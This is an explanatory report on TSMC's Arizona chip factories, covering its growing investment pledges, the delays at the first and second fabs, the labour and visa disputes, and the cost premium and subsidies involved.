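# TSMC Arizona: progress, delays and the limits of moving AI chip production out of Taiwan

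## What is TSMC building in Arizona?

TSMC Arizona is a group of semiconductor factories in Phoenix. Its owner, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The company's leading factories are in Taiwan. It announced the Arizona project in 2020 as a single $12 billion factory, and by July 2026 it had raised the planned total to $265 billion.

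As of December 2026, one of the Phoenix factories makes chips in large quantities, and has done so since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC completed the second building in 2025 and aims to start volume production there in the second half of 2027. It expects the third factory to follow by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date for it. TSMC pledged three-quarters of the $265 billion after the start of 2025, and none of the factories this later money is meant to fund makes chips yet.

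### Foundries, fabs and nodes

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. According to NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, a US government page about the project, TSMC pioneered the "pure-play" foundry in 1987, a type that sells no chips of its own. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm design processors and pay TSMC to make them. TSMC says it serves more than 500 companies.

A chip factory, or fab, builds layers of circuitry on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer holds many copies of the same design, which are cut apart into dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. A wafer can hold hundreds of small phone processors but only a few dozen of the largest AI dies, so foundries usually state their capacity in wafers per month. Counts of chips are harder to interpret. Apple says the Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, but as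 GeekRadar points out, one device can contain several chips, and the figure does not show what share of Apple's supply comes from Phoenix.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes, from older to newer, include N5, N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. People often write the first four as 5, 4, 3 and 2 nanometres (nm), but these are names, not measurements, and A14 does not mean every feature on the chip is 1.4 nm wide. A newer node gives customers more computing for the same electricity or silicon area. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that A14 would run 10–15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same space. Wei also said developing such a node, building the capacity and reaching high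 output now takes five to seven years.

A finished building is an early milestone. TSMC still has to install the equipment and get the line to produce working chips consistently, and each customer has to check that the new line makes its design correctly. Volume production, which means making chips for sale in large quantities, comes after that.

A die must be packaged before it can be used. The package protects it and connects it to the rest of the machine. Advanced packaging joins several dies through very dense connections, and most AI accelerators (the processors that do the bulk of AI computation) depend on it to place high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, right beside the processor. This work happens in separate plants from wafer production, and it can limit supply even when there are enough wafers. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers'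 growth.

According to NIST, TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, which process data rather than store it. This figure is best treated as rough because the NIST page dates from around the end of 2024 and does not define "leading-edge". Wei's remarks in July 2026 also suggest that the AI industry relies heavily on TSMC. He said that the main processors, graphics processors and custom accelerators in AI data centres are all made at TSMC on similar nodes, and that the company works with customers on how to divide the wafers among them.

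Samsung and Intel also run foundries, and an analyst on the July call observed that several American companies were talking to them. Wei replied that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, run test chips and prepare capacity with the manufacturer. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but a chip design does have to fit the process that will make it, so a customer cannot send the same files to a different factory. AI developers therefore depend on TSMC whether or not they deal with it directly. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade or a war could cut off chips that no other manufacturer could replace quickly. That is the main reason American governments have wanted some of the production moved.

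### The five pledges

TSMC reached $265 billion in five steps.

| Announced | Total pledged | Wafer fabs planned | Nodes named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 1 | 5 nm |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 2 | N4 in the first, 3 nm in the second |
| April 2024 | Over $65 billion | 3 | 4 nm; 3 nm and 2 nm; 2 nm or newer |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 6 | None for the three added fabs |
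| July 2026 | $265 billion | 6 and "several more" | 2 nm and newer for the added fabs |

TSMC (2020) first planned a single 5 nm fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. It intended to begin construction in 2021 and aimed to start production in 2024. It expected to spend a total of $12 billion on the project from 2021 to 2029. The company announced the plan on the understanding that the federal government and the state of Arizona would support it.

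In December 2022, when the first production tools arrived in Phoenix, TSMC (2022) added a second fab and more than tripled the budget. The first fab would now use N4, an improved version of the 5 nm generation, and the second would make 3 nm chips starting in 2026. TSMC planned for the two fabs to produce over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month, two and a half times the original plan.

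TSMC (2024) announced the third fab on the same day as a preliminary agreement for a federal grant under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States. The planned nodes also moved. Fastmarkets' *TSMC Arizona to receive $6.6 billion funding under CHIPS* reported that the second fab would make 2 nm chips as well as 3 nm, while the third would use 2 nm or something newer, depending on customer demand. In the final award, as NIST lists it, the second fab has only 3 nm, and the third has N2 and A16. (A16 combines the transistors of N2 with a power supply that reaches them from the back of the chip.)

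TSMC (2025) then added a far larger sum, $100 billion, for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research and development centre. The packaging plants would be its first in the United States, and the company said they would "complete the domestic AI supply chain". Wei linked the decision to the success of the first Arizona fab, to customers and to "needed government support". TSMC broke ground on the third fab the following month, during the visit described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*.

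Wei announced TSMC's fifth pledge to investors on 16 July 2026: another $100 billion for several more fabs at 2 nm and below and for additional advanced packaging. Wei attributed the pledge to demand from American customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), released the same day, presented it as a result of the trade deal the United States and Taiwan had announced in January.

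### What a pledge is worth

All of these totals are statements of intent. TSMC's 2020 headline announced its "intention" to build, and its 2025 headline said it "intends" to expand. The plans also became vaguer as the sums grew. In 2020 the company named a node, a monthly output, a start date and a spending period. In 2022 it still gave nodes, dates and an annual output. The 2025 release gives no opening dates or wafer output for the three added fabs. For the whole campus, TSMC now promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, which was already true of the two-fab plan in 2022.

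Two analysts on the July 2026 call asked Wei when the new $100 billion would turn into factories, and one asked whether to expect three years or five. Wei said TSMC had a plan and was trying to speed it up, but had no firm schedule because progress depends mostly on market conditions and customer demand. Asked how many fabs the money would buy, Wei said "probably additional four or more", and agreed that this number included both wafer fabs and packaging plants.

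TSMC can only estimate customer demand. Wei told another analyst on the same call that every customer tells the truth about how many chips it will need, but "all the truth together is not a truth". In other words, the customers' forecasts add up to more than the market will take, so TSMC has to discount them before it builds. Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030 but did not rule out a dip before then. If demand did dip, TSMC could delay its Arizona schedule without breaking any promise it has made about dates.

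TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on capital investment worldwide in 2026. At that rate, $265 billion would take the whole company more than four years to spend. The budget will probably grow, since chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that spending over the next three years would be well above that of the past three. But the budget also has to cover projects elsewhere, including 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs that TSMC is building in Taiwan over the next several years.

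It is unclear how many of TSMC's planned Arizona plants will be wafer fabs. The U.S. Department of Commerce says that the July pledge adds four facilities, for a total of 12 wafer and packaging plants. The Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's development agency, lists 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Excluding the research centre, both totals are 12, because the March 2025 plan had six fabs and two packaging plants and the July pledge adds four facilities. But the state assumes that all four will be wafer fabs, while Wei said that the new money would also pay for packaging plants. "12 facilities" is the safer description, because TSMC has not said anything as definite as "10 fabs".

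TSMC did build the fab it promised in 2020, on a newer node than it had first planned, and has since put up a second and started a third. The $265 billion is best understood as what TSMC would spend on the campus if demand for AI chips holds up. The earlier fabs are much more certain than the later ones.

### The fifth fab and the $365 billion figure

President Donald Trump joined Wei in Phoenix for the groundbreaking on 4 December. TSMC also dedicated its South Campus that day, an extension that brings the site to 2,000 acres. The company's statement, published in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), lists 4 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm and eventually A14 among the technologies for the two campuses, along with advanced packaging. TSMC expects more than 18,000 people to work at the completed site. In July it had just over 3,500 employees in the state.

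TSMC's plans for Arizona now include its A14 process technology. The company plans to begin volume production of A14 in 2028, but it has not said when production will start in Phoenix. AMD has said it will use A14 in Phoenix for future high-performance products, which it has not named.

TSMC and the White House gave different totals for the investment. At the ceremony, Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said that this brought the total to $365 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026), a Fox Business report, described the $100 billion as new money. Later that day, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), a TSMC spokesperson explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion from the July earnings call, and the company wrote that its official Arizona investment "remains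 US$265 billion". When Reuters asked the White House about the difference, an official repeated the $365 billion figure.

The record supports TSMC. In its July announcement, the Commerce Department had already added the $100 billion to the earlier $165 billion, for a total of $265 billion, so the higher figure appears to count the same pledge twice. The list of projects did not grow either. Reuters reports 12 fabrication and packaging facilities and a research centre, the same as in July. The fifth fab does not seem to depend on the July money, since TSMC was already planning six fabs by March 2025.

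TSMC's $265 billion figure covers only Arizona, not a possible plant in Texas. Wei confirmed on the October 2026 earnings call that TSMC had sent a team to assess Texas (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). A plant there would need its own approvals, as GeekRadar notes.

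## How late were the factories, and why?

The first Arizona fab started volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, meeting the 2024 target TSMC set in 2020. It has a reputation for lateness because TSMC announced in July 2023 that production would slip to 2025, though it then started earlier than that. The second fab is behind its original schedule. TSMC promised 3 nm chips there in 2026 and now expects to make them in the third quarter of 2027. The two delays arose at different stages and probably had different causes.

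### From groundbreaking to volume production

Builders first put up the shell, meaning the foundations, frame, roof and outer walls. They then fit out the clean room inside it, where filters constantly remove dust from the air because a single particle can ruin a chip. Around the clean room, they install the systems that supply ultrapure water, gases, chemicals and steady power.

Equipment installation comes next. A large fab holds hundreds of machines from many suppliers, whose specialists usually position and calibrate them. Pipefitters and electricians then connect each machine to power, gas, water and exhaust lines. Construction workers and equipment specialists therefore work side by side, which helps explain why TSMC and the unions later disagreed about whether local workers had the right skills.

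Engineers then qualify the process by running test wafers through the whole line, measuring the results and adjusting the machines until yield and reliability are good enough. TSMC's Arizona fabs use processes that already run in Taiwan, so the engineers have a known result to match. Once customers have checked their own designs on the new line, volume production starts, and output usually keeps rising for months as TSMC adds machines.

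These stages can overlap. Machines may enter one finished part of a clean room while builders are still working on another.

### Promised and actual dates

| Fab | First target for production | Later targets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 (set in May 2020) | 2025 (July 2023) | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 2 | 2026 (set in December 2022) | 2027 or 2028 (January 2024), then 2028; second half of 2027 (January 2026); third quarter of 2027 (October 2026) | Building complete, equipment going in |
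| 3 | By the end of the decade | None more precise | Under construction since April 2025 |
| 4 | None | None | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| 5 | None | None | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |

TSMC began building the first fab in April 2021, on what its then chairman Mark Liu called "an aggressive schedule". The first machines arrived in December 2022. Volume production began about three and a half years after construction did, going by the date in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The fab therefore started production in the year planned in 2020, though only just, and earlier than forecast in 2023. The start date does not show how soon it reached the originally planned 20,000 wafers a month.

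How late the second fab is depends on which target it is measured against. If TSMC keeps to its current schedule, the fab will be roughly a year behind the target set in December 2022. But by January 2026 the working date was 2028. When Wei announced that month that production would start in the second half of 2027, Focus Taiwan accurately reported that TSMC had brought it forward. 张's transcript of the October 2026 call narrows the date to the third quarter of 2027, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) still gave that target in December.

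The third fab, which TSMC intends for N2 and A16, has not missed its production target, but that target is only "by the end of the decade". Reports differ on when its equipment will be installed. Focus Taiwan wrote in January 2026 that installation would begin later that year, while *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gave September 2027. The date may have slipped, but it seems more likely that the January report confused the third fab with the second, whose equipment was due in late 2026. TSMC had broken ground on the third fab only nine months before that report.

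### Were there too few skilled workers?

The first fab fell behind schedule during equipment installation. On the July 2023 earnings call, Liu said too few workers had the specialised expertise to install equipment in a semiconductor-grade building (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan for a short period to train local workers. The Hill noted that Liu did not mention any effect on the second fab.

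Arizona's construction unions rejected this explanation. Four days after the call, UA Local 469, a union of about 4,000 pipefitters, plumbers, welders and ventilation technicians, began a petition asking elected officials to block the visas. According to Taipei Times (2023), Aaron Butler, president of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, accused TSMC in an opinion piece of blaming American workers for its own delays. Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers* reports his argument that local trades had built fabs for Intel for 40 years and had supplied all the labour hours TSMC requested. Butler also complained that TSMC had not said which skills the Arizonans lacked, and argued that it wanted cheaper workers.

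The two sides also disagreed on how many people were coming. The petition page put the number at more than 500, according to Manufacturing Dive, or more than 800, according to South China Morning Post's *US trade union fights TSMC plan to use Taiwanese workers*. TSMC said it had not settled the number but that it would be "extremely limited". It also told Manufacturing Dive that the visitors would not affect the nearly 12,000 workers already on the site.

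The unions' own evidence suggests that at least one trade was short of workers. The day before Liu's announcement, Harris (2023) reported in *The American Prospect* that the electricians' union had called for 120 qualified electricians for the site the previous week and found none available. A union representative said the shortage had lasted two years and blamed the pay, which was too low to bring people to Phoenix in extreme heat. Pipefitters earned more, and Butler said they had less trouble filling requests. Butler's claim that the unions had met TSMC's requests may therefore have been true of pipefitters, but it is hard to reconcile with what the electricians said.

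According to the union representatives Harris interviewed, TSMC also made the shortage worse. Electricians on the site received $5 an hour in incentive pay on top of a negotiated wage of $33.65. On 10 July they learned that the incentive would end, and at least 50 of them decided to leave. A week later they heard that it would return. TSMC then offered a union contractor 25 non-union workers recruited from Taiwan, and the contractor refused. One representative thought TSMC had created the shortage on purpose to bring in foreign workers, but a clumsy attempt to save money would explain the events just as well. TSMC declined to comment on the article.

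TSMC claimed a shortage of people who knew how to install its particular machines, not of builders in general. The unions partly conceded the point when they asked for training, and by August 2023 they were in talks with TSMC about having the visiting specialists train local workers. The trades council's spokesperson told Manufacturing Dive that Intel had built such a training partnership over years and that the unions wanted the same with TSMC. Arizona had experienced fab builders, but TSMC was new to the state and had not trained them on its equipment before it needed them, which was at least partly a failure of planning.

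### Visas, safety and the December 2023 agreement

TSMC sought E-2 visas, which are temporary and open to certain employees of foreign investors. (Manufacturing Dive called them EB-2 visas, which lead to permanent residence and do not fit the short stays TSMC described.) The unions feared that a visa meant for specialists would let the company replace ordinary construction workers. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said in response to their petition that existing law determines who is eligible.

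The petition also accused TSMC of putting profit above workers' safety. In August 2023 Governor Katie Hobbs announced a voluntary agreement for TSMC to exceed federal safety standards. It included closer oversight by the state's safety agency and more training for foremen and workers, according to Arizona Public Radio (2023). TSMC Arizona's president, Brian Harrison, said in a statement carried by Yuma Daily News that safety was part of the company's culture. The agreement did not establish that the site was more dangerous than other large projects.

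TSMC and the trades council settled much of the dispute in December 2023. Their joint statement, in GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023), covers construction and equipment installation. TSMC agreed to help develop union training programmes, share safety audits and incident records, and meet the unions every quarter. At one of those meetings each year, they would forecast how many workers the site would need. The unions accepted that TSMC or its suppliers might have to employ foreign workers with specialised experience. The first fab entered volume production about a year later. The training, better planning and foreign workers may all have helped, but no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

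The visa dispute returned in January 2025, when NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Call for Federal Action* (2025) cited news reports that about half of the workers at the plant came from Taiwan. The national union federation argued that foreign construction workers should need H-2B visas, which the government issues only after finding too few qualified Americans. But the figure is weak evidence about construction, because the fab was already making chips by then and the federation did not separate builders from the engineers and technicians who ran it.

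### The discrimination suit

In August 2024 Deborah Howington, a recruitment manager at TSMC's San Jose office, sued the company for employment discrimination. That November the suit became a proposed class action with 13 plaintiffs. They alleged that TSMC favoured Taiwanese and Chinese workers in hiring, promotion and dismissal, and that managers shouted at Americans in public and called them "lazy" and "stupid" (Taipei Times, 2025). As evidence of a pattern, they said that the vast majority of TSMC's 2,668 North American workers at the end of 2023 came from Taiwan and China. TSMC denied the accusations.

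TSMC needed people who already knew its processes to start a new fab, so a high share of Taiwanese staff does not prove discrimination. The accounts of abuse, if true, would be harder to explain this way. A commentator in Culpium's *TSMC Built a Bamboo Ladder. Trump Might Yet Shake It* called some of the alleged conduct egregious but judged the racial claim weak because it rests almost entirely on a preference for Mandarin speakers.

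By July 2025 the court had dealt mainly with procedure and had not ruled on whether the allegations were true. In February 2025 it refused TSMC's request to restrict what the plaintiffs and their lawyers could say publicly, and kept most of the disputed allegations public, according to Midpage's *Howington v. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., Ltd* (2025). The plaintiffs then sought to add 15 people from Arizona, and TSMC objected that their claims against an Arizona employer did not belong in a California court. Tom's Hardware's *Chipmaking giant TSMC hit with class action lawsuit in the U.S* reported that by July 2025 the case had more than 30 plaintiffs and included claims of unsafe conditions at the Phoenix fab. TSMC said it would not comment outside court filings and would keep building a safe and inclusive workplace, according to FTV News' *TSMC faces discrimination class action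 lawsuit in US*.

The suit has little bearing on the 2023 delay because it is mostly about how TSMC treated its own employees, while the delay concerned people who install machines, many of whom work for contractors and suppliers. But if the allegations are true, TSMC could find it harder to keep the American engineers it needs for the later fabs.

### Permits, suppliers, subsidies and weak demand

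Wei has publicly blamed permits and local rules for slow progress in Arizona. They may well have slowed work on the site, but TSMC still started construction in 2021 as planned, and Liu did not mention them when announcing the 2023 delay. More recently, TSMC was applying for a permit for its fourth fab in January 2026 and had begun preparing the site by late July, according to Chen. Six months is not obviously a severe delay, though a builder may need many more permits after that.

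Inexperienced suppliers may also have contributed to the delay, because a fab with few experienced contractors nearby has to bring in specialists from abroad when something goes wrong. Liu said in July 2023 that the network of chip suppliers around TSMC's overseas sites was at an early stage compared with Taiwan's, but he gave this as a reason for higher costs, not for the delay.

Some critics thought TSMC was complaining about labour to get more money. Todd Achilles, a researcher at the American Economic Liberties Project, a think tank that promotes competition, told Harris that TSMC was "completely positioning" for more generous government treatment. TSMC was seeking CHIPS Act money at the time, so it had a motive to stress how hard the project was. It then beat its revised date, which fits Achilles's view but also fits a real problem that TSMC solved faster than expected. TSMC had started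 the fab before Congress passed the CHIPS Act and was already installing expensive machines, so leaving them idle to strengthen a grant application would have been costly.

Subsidies are a better explanation for the second fab's delay, which arose earlier in construction, while the shell was still going up. In January 2024 Liu said TSMC had not settled which technology the building would use, and put production back by a year or two, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility*. A company cannot order all the machines for a fab until it has chosen the process. TSMC announced new plans for the building three months later, on the same day as its preliminary grant agreement. Liu had told investors in 2023 that overseas decisions depended on customers' needs and "the necessary level of government support".

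TSMC also had less need for a second fab in July 2023. It expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year and was tightening capital spending. Processors for AI servers brought in only about 6% of revenue. With demand weak, TSMC had little to lose by waiting, and it gained time to see what the government would offer. The timing fits this explanation well but does not show how much of the delay was due to subsidies and how much to demand.

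### The comparison with Kumamoto

People who say Arizona was slow usually compare it with TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan. TSMC began building that fab in 2022, a year after it started in Phoenix, and both fabs entered volume production in late 2024. Kumamoto was on schedule when Liu announced the Arizona delay in July 2023.

But Kumamoto was an easier project. It makes chips on 12 to 28 nm processes, which are several generations older than N4 and do not need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses the industry's most complex machines. Manufacturing Dive reported that TSMC struggled to find installers in Phoenix for equipment that included one of these machines. So some of the one-year difference comes from the technology, and the comparison cannot show how much comes from Arizona's workforce or rules.

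Comparing 3 nm fabs would be fairer, although it relies on planned dates. Work on TSMC's second Kumamoto fab had begun by January 2026, and the company now expects to make 3 nm chips there in 2028. 张 reported that TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in October 2026 and plans volume production there in the first half of 2028. The Tainan fab would take less than two years from announcement to production, while Arizona's second fab, already under construction in December 2022, will have taken more than four and a half years to reach production. TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before the announcement, and it chose to go slowly in Arizona for part of that time, but the gap is still large.

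### How good are the yields?

The City of Phoenix says on its website that the first fab's yields are "comparable" to those at TSMC's facilities in Taiwan. It gives no figures and does not say who measured the yields, when, or for which chips. The data almost certainly come from TSMC, since foundries measure their own yields and rarely publish them. The city's mayor also praises TSMC's investment on the same page, so the statement is not an independent assessment.

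The claim is still believable, because TSMC already knew N4 well when the Phoenix line opened, and matching a mature process is easier than starting a new one. Chen also reported in July 2026 that the fab was contributing to profits, which would be difficult with poor yields. If the claim is right, Arizona's workers can run an advanced line about as well as Taiwan's once it is working. The second fab will be a harder test because 3 nm is a newer and more complex process.

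### Why is the second fab moving faster now?

TSMC wanted to speed up to meet demand. Wei said in January 2026 that American customers had urged the company to accelerate production. TSMC does not usually add capacity for a node once it has reached its target, but according to 张's transcript it made an exception for 3 nm and was building new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan at the same time. By October 2026 it expected its annual revenue to grow by about 44%, in a very different market from that of 2023.

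Even with strong demand, the new schedule depends on TSMC installing equipment much faster than it did at the first fab. That fab took nearly two years to go from receiving its first machines to volume production, or about 15 months counting from July 2023, when Liu said the critical phase of installation was starting. At the second fab, equipment began arriving around October 2026 and production is due by September 2027, which leaves about a year at most. A shorter installation is realistic because TSMC now has trained workers, local contractors and a running fab next door.

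For now, demand is the better-supported explanation, because customers' requests are on record and the time saved through learning is still only planned. Tight supplies of chipmaking equipment, which TSMC acknowledged in October, could still disrupt the schedule. Volume production at the second fab by September 2027 would be good evidence that TSMC has learned to build faster in Arizona.

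## What does production in Arizona cost, and who pays for it?

A wafer made in Arizona costs more than the same wafer made in Taiwan. Published estimates of the gap range from less than 10% to about 50%, partly because they measure different things. TSMC's shareholders, its customers and American taxpayers share the extra cost. TSMC Arizona has nevertheless been profitable since 2025.

### Building a fab, making a wafer and buying one

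The cost of a new fab covers the building and its machines, and TSMC pays most of it before it sells any wafers from the fab. The cost of making a wafer includes a share of that investment, plus wages, materials, power and maintenance. The price of a wafer is what TSMC and a customer agree on, and it can change while costs stay the same.

The cost gap with Taiwan is widest for buildings. In January 2023 Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, told investors that the buildings and facilities of an American fab could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan. But most of the money for a fab goes on machines, which cost roughly the same anywhere.

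Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $10 billion, of which $8 billion is for machines and $2 billion for the building. If the building cost four times as much in Arizona, the fab would cost $16 billion, or 60% more. The cost of its wafers would rise by less than that, because accountants depreciate assets, spreading their cost over the years they are in use. With the machines depreciated over five years and the building over 20, annual depreciation would be $1.7 billion in Taiwan and $2 billion in Arizona, a difference of 18%.

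Depreciation is only part of the cost of a wafer. In its 2025 financial statements, TSMC reported NT$638 billion of depreciation within its cost of revenue, which is what it spends to make the products it sells. Depreciation was about 42% of that cost, given revenue of NT$3.81 trillion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs) of around 60%. In this example, a fab that costs 60% more to build makes wafers that cost only about 7% more.

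### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Date | What it measures | Arizona or US premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris Chang, TSMC's founder | April 2022 | Cost of making chips in the United States | About 50% |
| TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm | March 2025 | Cost of processing a wafer in Arizona | Less than 10% |
| Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive | July 2025 | What AMD pays for chips from Arizona | More than 5%, less than 20% |

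Chang's estimate predates the Arizona fab, and he based it on TSMC's experience at a plant it set up in Washington State in the 1990s. That plant processes smaller, 8-inch wafers and made an operating loss of NT$660 million in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report. A small, old plant is a poor guide to a large campus, but it shows that an American fab can remain expensive long after its start-up period.

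TechInsights argued that wages hardly matter because fabs are so automated, and estimated that labor makes up less than 2% of the cost of a wafer. But employee costs were about 15% of TSMC's cost of revenue in 2025, or NT$236 billion. The two figures probably cover different costs, since TSMC's includes bonuses and the pay of staff who package and test chips. Still, if Arizona's staff cost twice as much per wafer as Taiwan's, labor could raise the cost of a wafer by as much as 15%. Including the more expensive building, Arizona's costs would then be a little over 20% higher than Taiwan's, before any difference in materials or output.

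Scale matters because a fab's depreciation is nearly the same whether it is full or half empty, so at half capacity the depreciation per wafer is about twice as high. A single fab also has fewer nearby plants with which to share engineers, spare parts and suppliers. Supply problems can be expensive too. An industrial gas shortage briefly disrupted production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026).

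Su's figure is compatible with Chang's much higher one because Su was describing a price. With a gross margin of 60%, a wafer that sells for $100 costs TSMC $40 to make. If making it in Arizona cost $60, or 50% more, TSMC could raise the price by 20%, to $120, and still earn $60 of gross profit. Su's range of 5–20% would therefore fit a cost gap of roughly 12–50% if TSMC passed on exactly the extra cost.

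The size of the cost gap remains uncertain after all three estimates. A gap near 50% is plausible for a new line that is not yet running at full capacity. A gap nearer 20% seems more likely for an established line at full capacity, but only TSMC has the data to check.

### What TSMC says about its margins

TSMC does not publish the cost of a wafer in Arizona, but it does report gross margin dilution, the number of percentage points by which its newer overseas fabs lower the company's gross margin. In October 2025, it expected dilution of 1–2 points for that year, Taiwan News reported. A year later, according to 张's transcript, Huang put it at close to 2 points for 2026 and expected it to widen to 3–4 points over the next several years.

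If overseas production reduced TSMC's gross margin by 2 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, in line with the full-year forecast, it cost the company about $0.9 billion of gross profit on revenue of $46.7 billion. TSMC still made a gross profit of about $31 billion, a margin of 66.4%. Without the overseas fabs' extra costs, the margin would have been about 68.4%.

The 2 points also include fabs outside the United States, such as the one in Kumamoto. Dilution is the overseas fabs' share of revenue multiplied by the difference between their gross margin and that of the other fabs, so 2 points of dilution does not mean that an Arizona wafer costs 2% more. Dilution is 2 points if overseas fabs bring in 5% of revenue at a margin 40 points lower, or 10% of revenue at a margin 20 points lower. It can therefore widen to 3–4 points even while Arizona becomes more efficient, because a larger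 share of TSMC's production takes place there.

TSMC can afford the overseas fabs' drag on its margin for now. On its July 2026 call, TSMC said it expected the start of N2 production to lower its margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of the year, more than all the overseas fabs together. Its gross margin was still about 7 percentage points higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If demand fell, the overseas fabs would be harder to afford, because TSMC would have less room to raise prices and the new fabs' depreciation would continue.

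### Is the Arizona business profitable?

In 2025 TSMC Arizona made a net profit of NT$16.1 billion, or about $510 million, on revenue of NT$66.8 billion, according to TSMC's annual report. It had lost NT$14.3 billion the year before. But its operating income, which excludes interest, tax and similar items, was only NT$5.4 billion. The annual report does not break down the other two-thirds of the net profit, which may include interest on cash that TSMC has put into the subsidiary.

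Operating income was 8% of revenue in Arizona and 38% at TSMC's subsidiary in Nanjing, China. The Nanjing fab makes older, less valuable chips, but TrendForce notes that the fab has already depreciated most of its equipment. Arizona's machines are new, and their depreciation charges are at their highest.

Profits have also been uneven. They fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third (TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025)). In the first half of 2026 they reached NT$36.1 billion, more than twice the total for 2025, which made Arizona TSMC's most profitable overseas subsidiary (TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026)). That was still only about 2.4% of TSMC's net profit (TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits* (2026)). The second fab will probably reduce Arizona's profits at first,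 because TSMC will start charging depreciation on it before its output is high.

The Arizona subsidiary can make these profits even if production costs more there than in Taiwan, because subsidies help pay for the equipment and TSMC can charge more for American wafers. The subsidiary's revenue may also depend on prices set inside the group, since TSMC sells to American customers through a separate company, TSMC North America. The profits show that the first fab can cover its costs under these conditions, which was uncertain when it was losing money in 2024.

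### What customers pay

In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC's wafer prices depend on the production site as well as the technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). TSMC does not publish its price list, so Su's range remains the best public evidence of what an American customer pays.

TSMC is in a strong position to pass on its costs. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that people in the supply chain heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly on the October call. Wei had told analysts in July that TSMC would not raise prices suddenly, because its customers had to survive too, but that still leaves plenty of room for a premium of 10 or 20%.

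AI companies can absorb such a premium more easily than most other chip buyers. If a wafer cost $20,000 and yielded 50 working AI dies, each die would cost $400, and a 20% premium would add $80. The finished accelerator also contains expensive memory and packaging and can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The same percentage matters more to a maker of cheap phones, which has less profit to cover it.

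### Grants, loans and the tax credit

The CHIPS Act gave TSMC Arizona a grant of up to $6.6 billion. TSMC and the Commerce Department signed preliminary terms in April 2024, and the department finalized the award that November. It pays in stages as TSMC meets construction and production milestones. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC had received nothing by August 2024. Huang said in January 2025 that the first $1.5 billion had arrived in the fourth quarter.

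The amount the United States has paid since then is less clear, because TSMC's financial statements do not divide government grants by country. Grants from the American, Japanese, German and Chinese governments together came to NT$75.2 billion in 2024 and NT$76.3 billion in 2025. Taiwan News converted the two-year total to $4.82 billion.

The grant covers about 10% of the $65 billion that TSMC had pledged when it won the award, but only 2.5% of the current $265 billion. The award also offered up to $5 billion in loans. TSMC would have to repay these, so they would help only by making borrowing cheaper or easier, and TSMC has little need of that with about $126 billion in cash and securities.

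The investment tax credit is probably worth far more than the grant. The CHIPS Act set it at 25% of qualifying spending on chip factories and equipment, and companies can receive it as cash if it exceeds their tax bill. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025. If all of the first $65 billion qualified, the credit would be worth about $16 billion at the old rate and $23 billion at the new one. The real figure will be lower because some spending does not qualify, but even half of either amount would exceed the grant.

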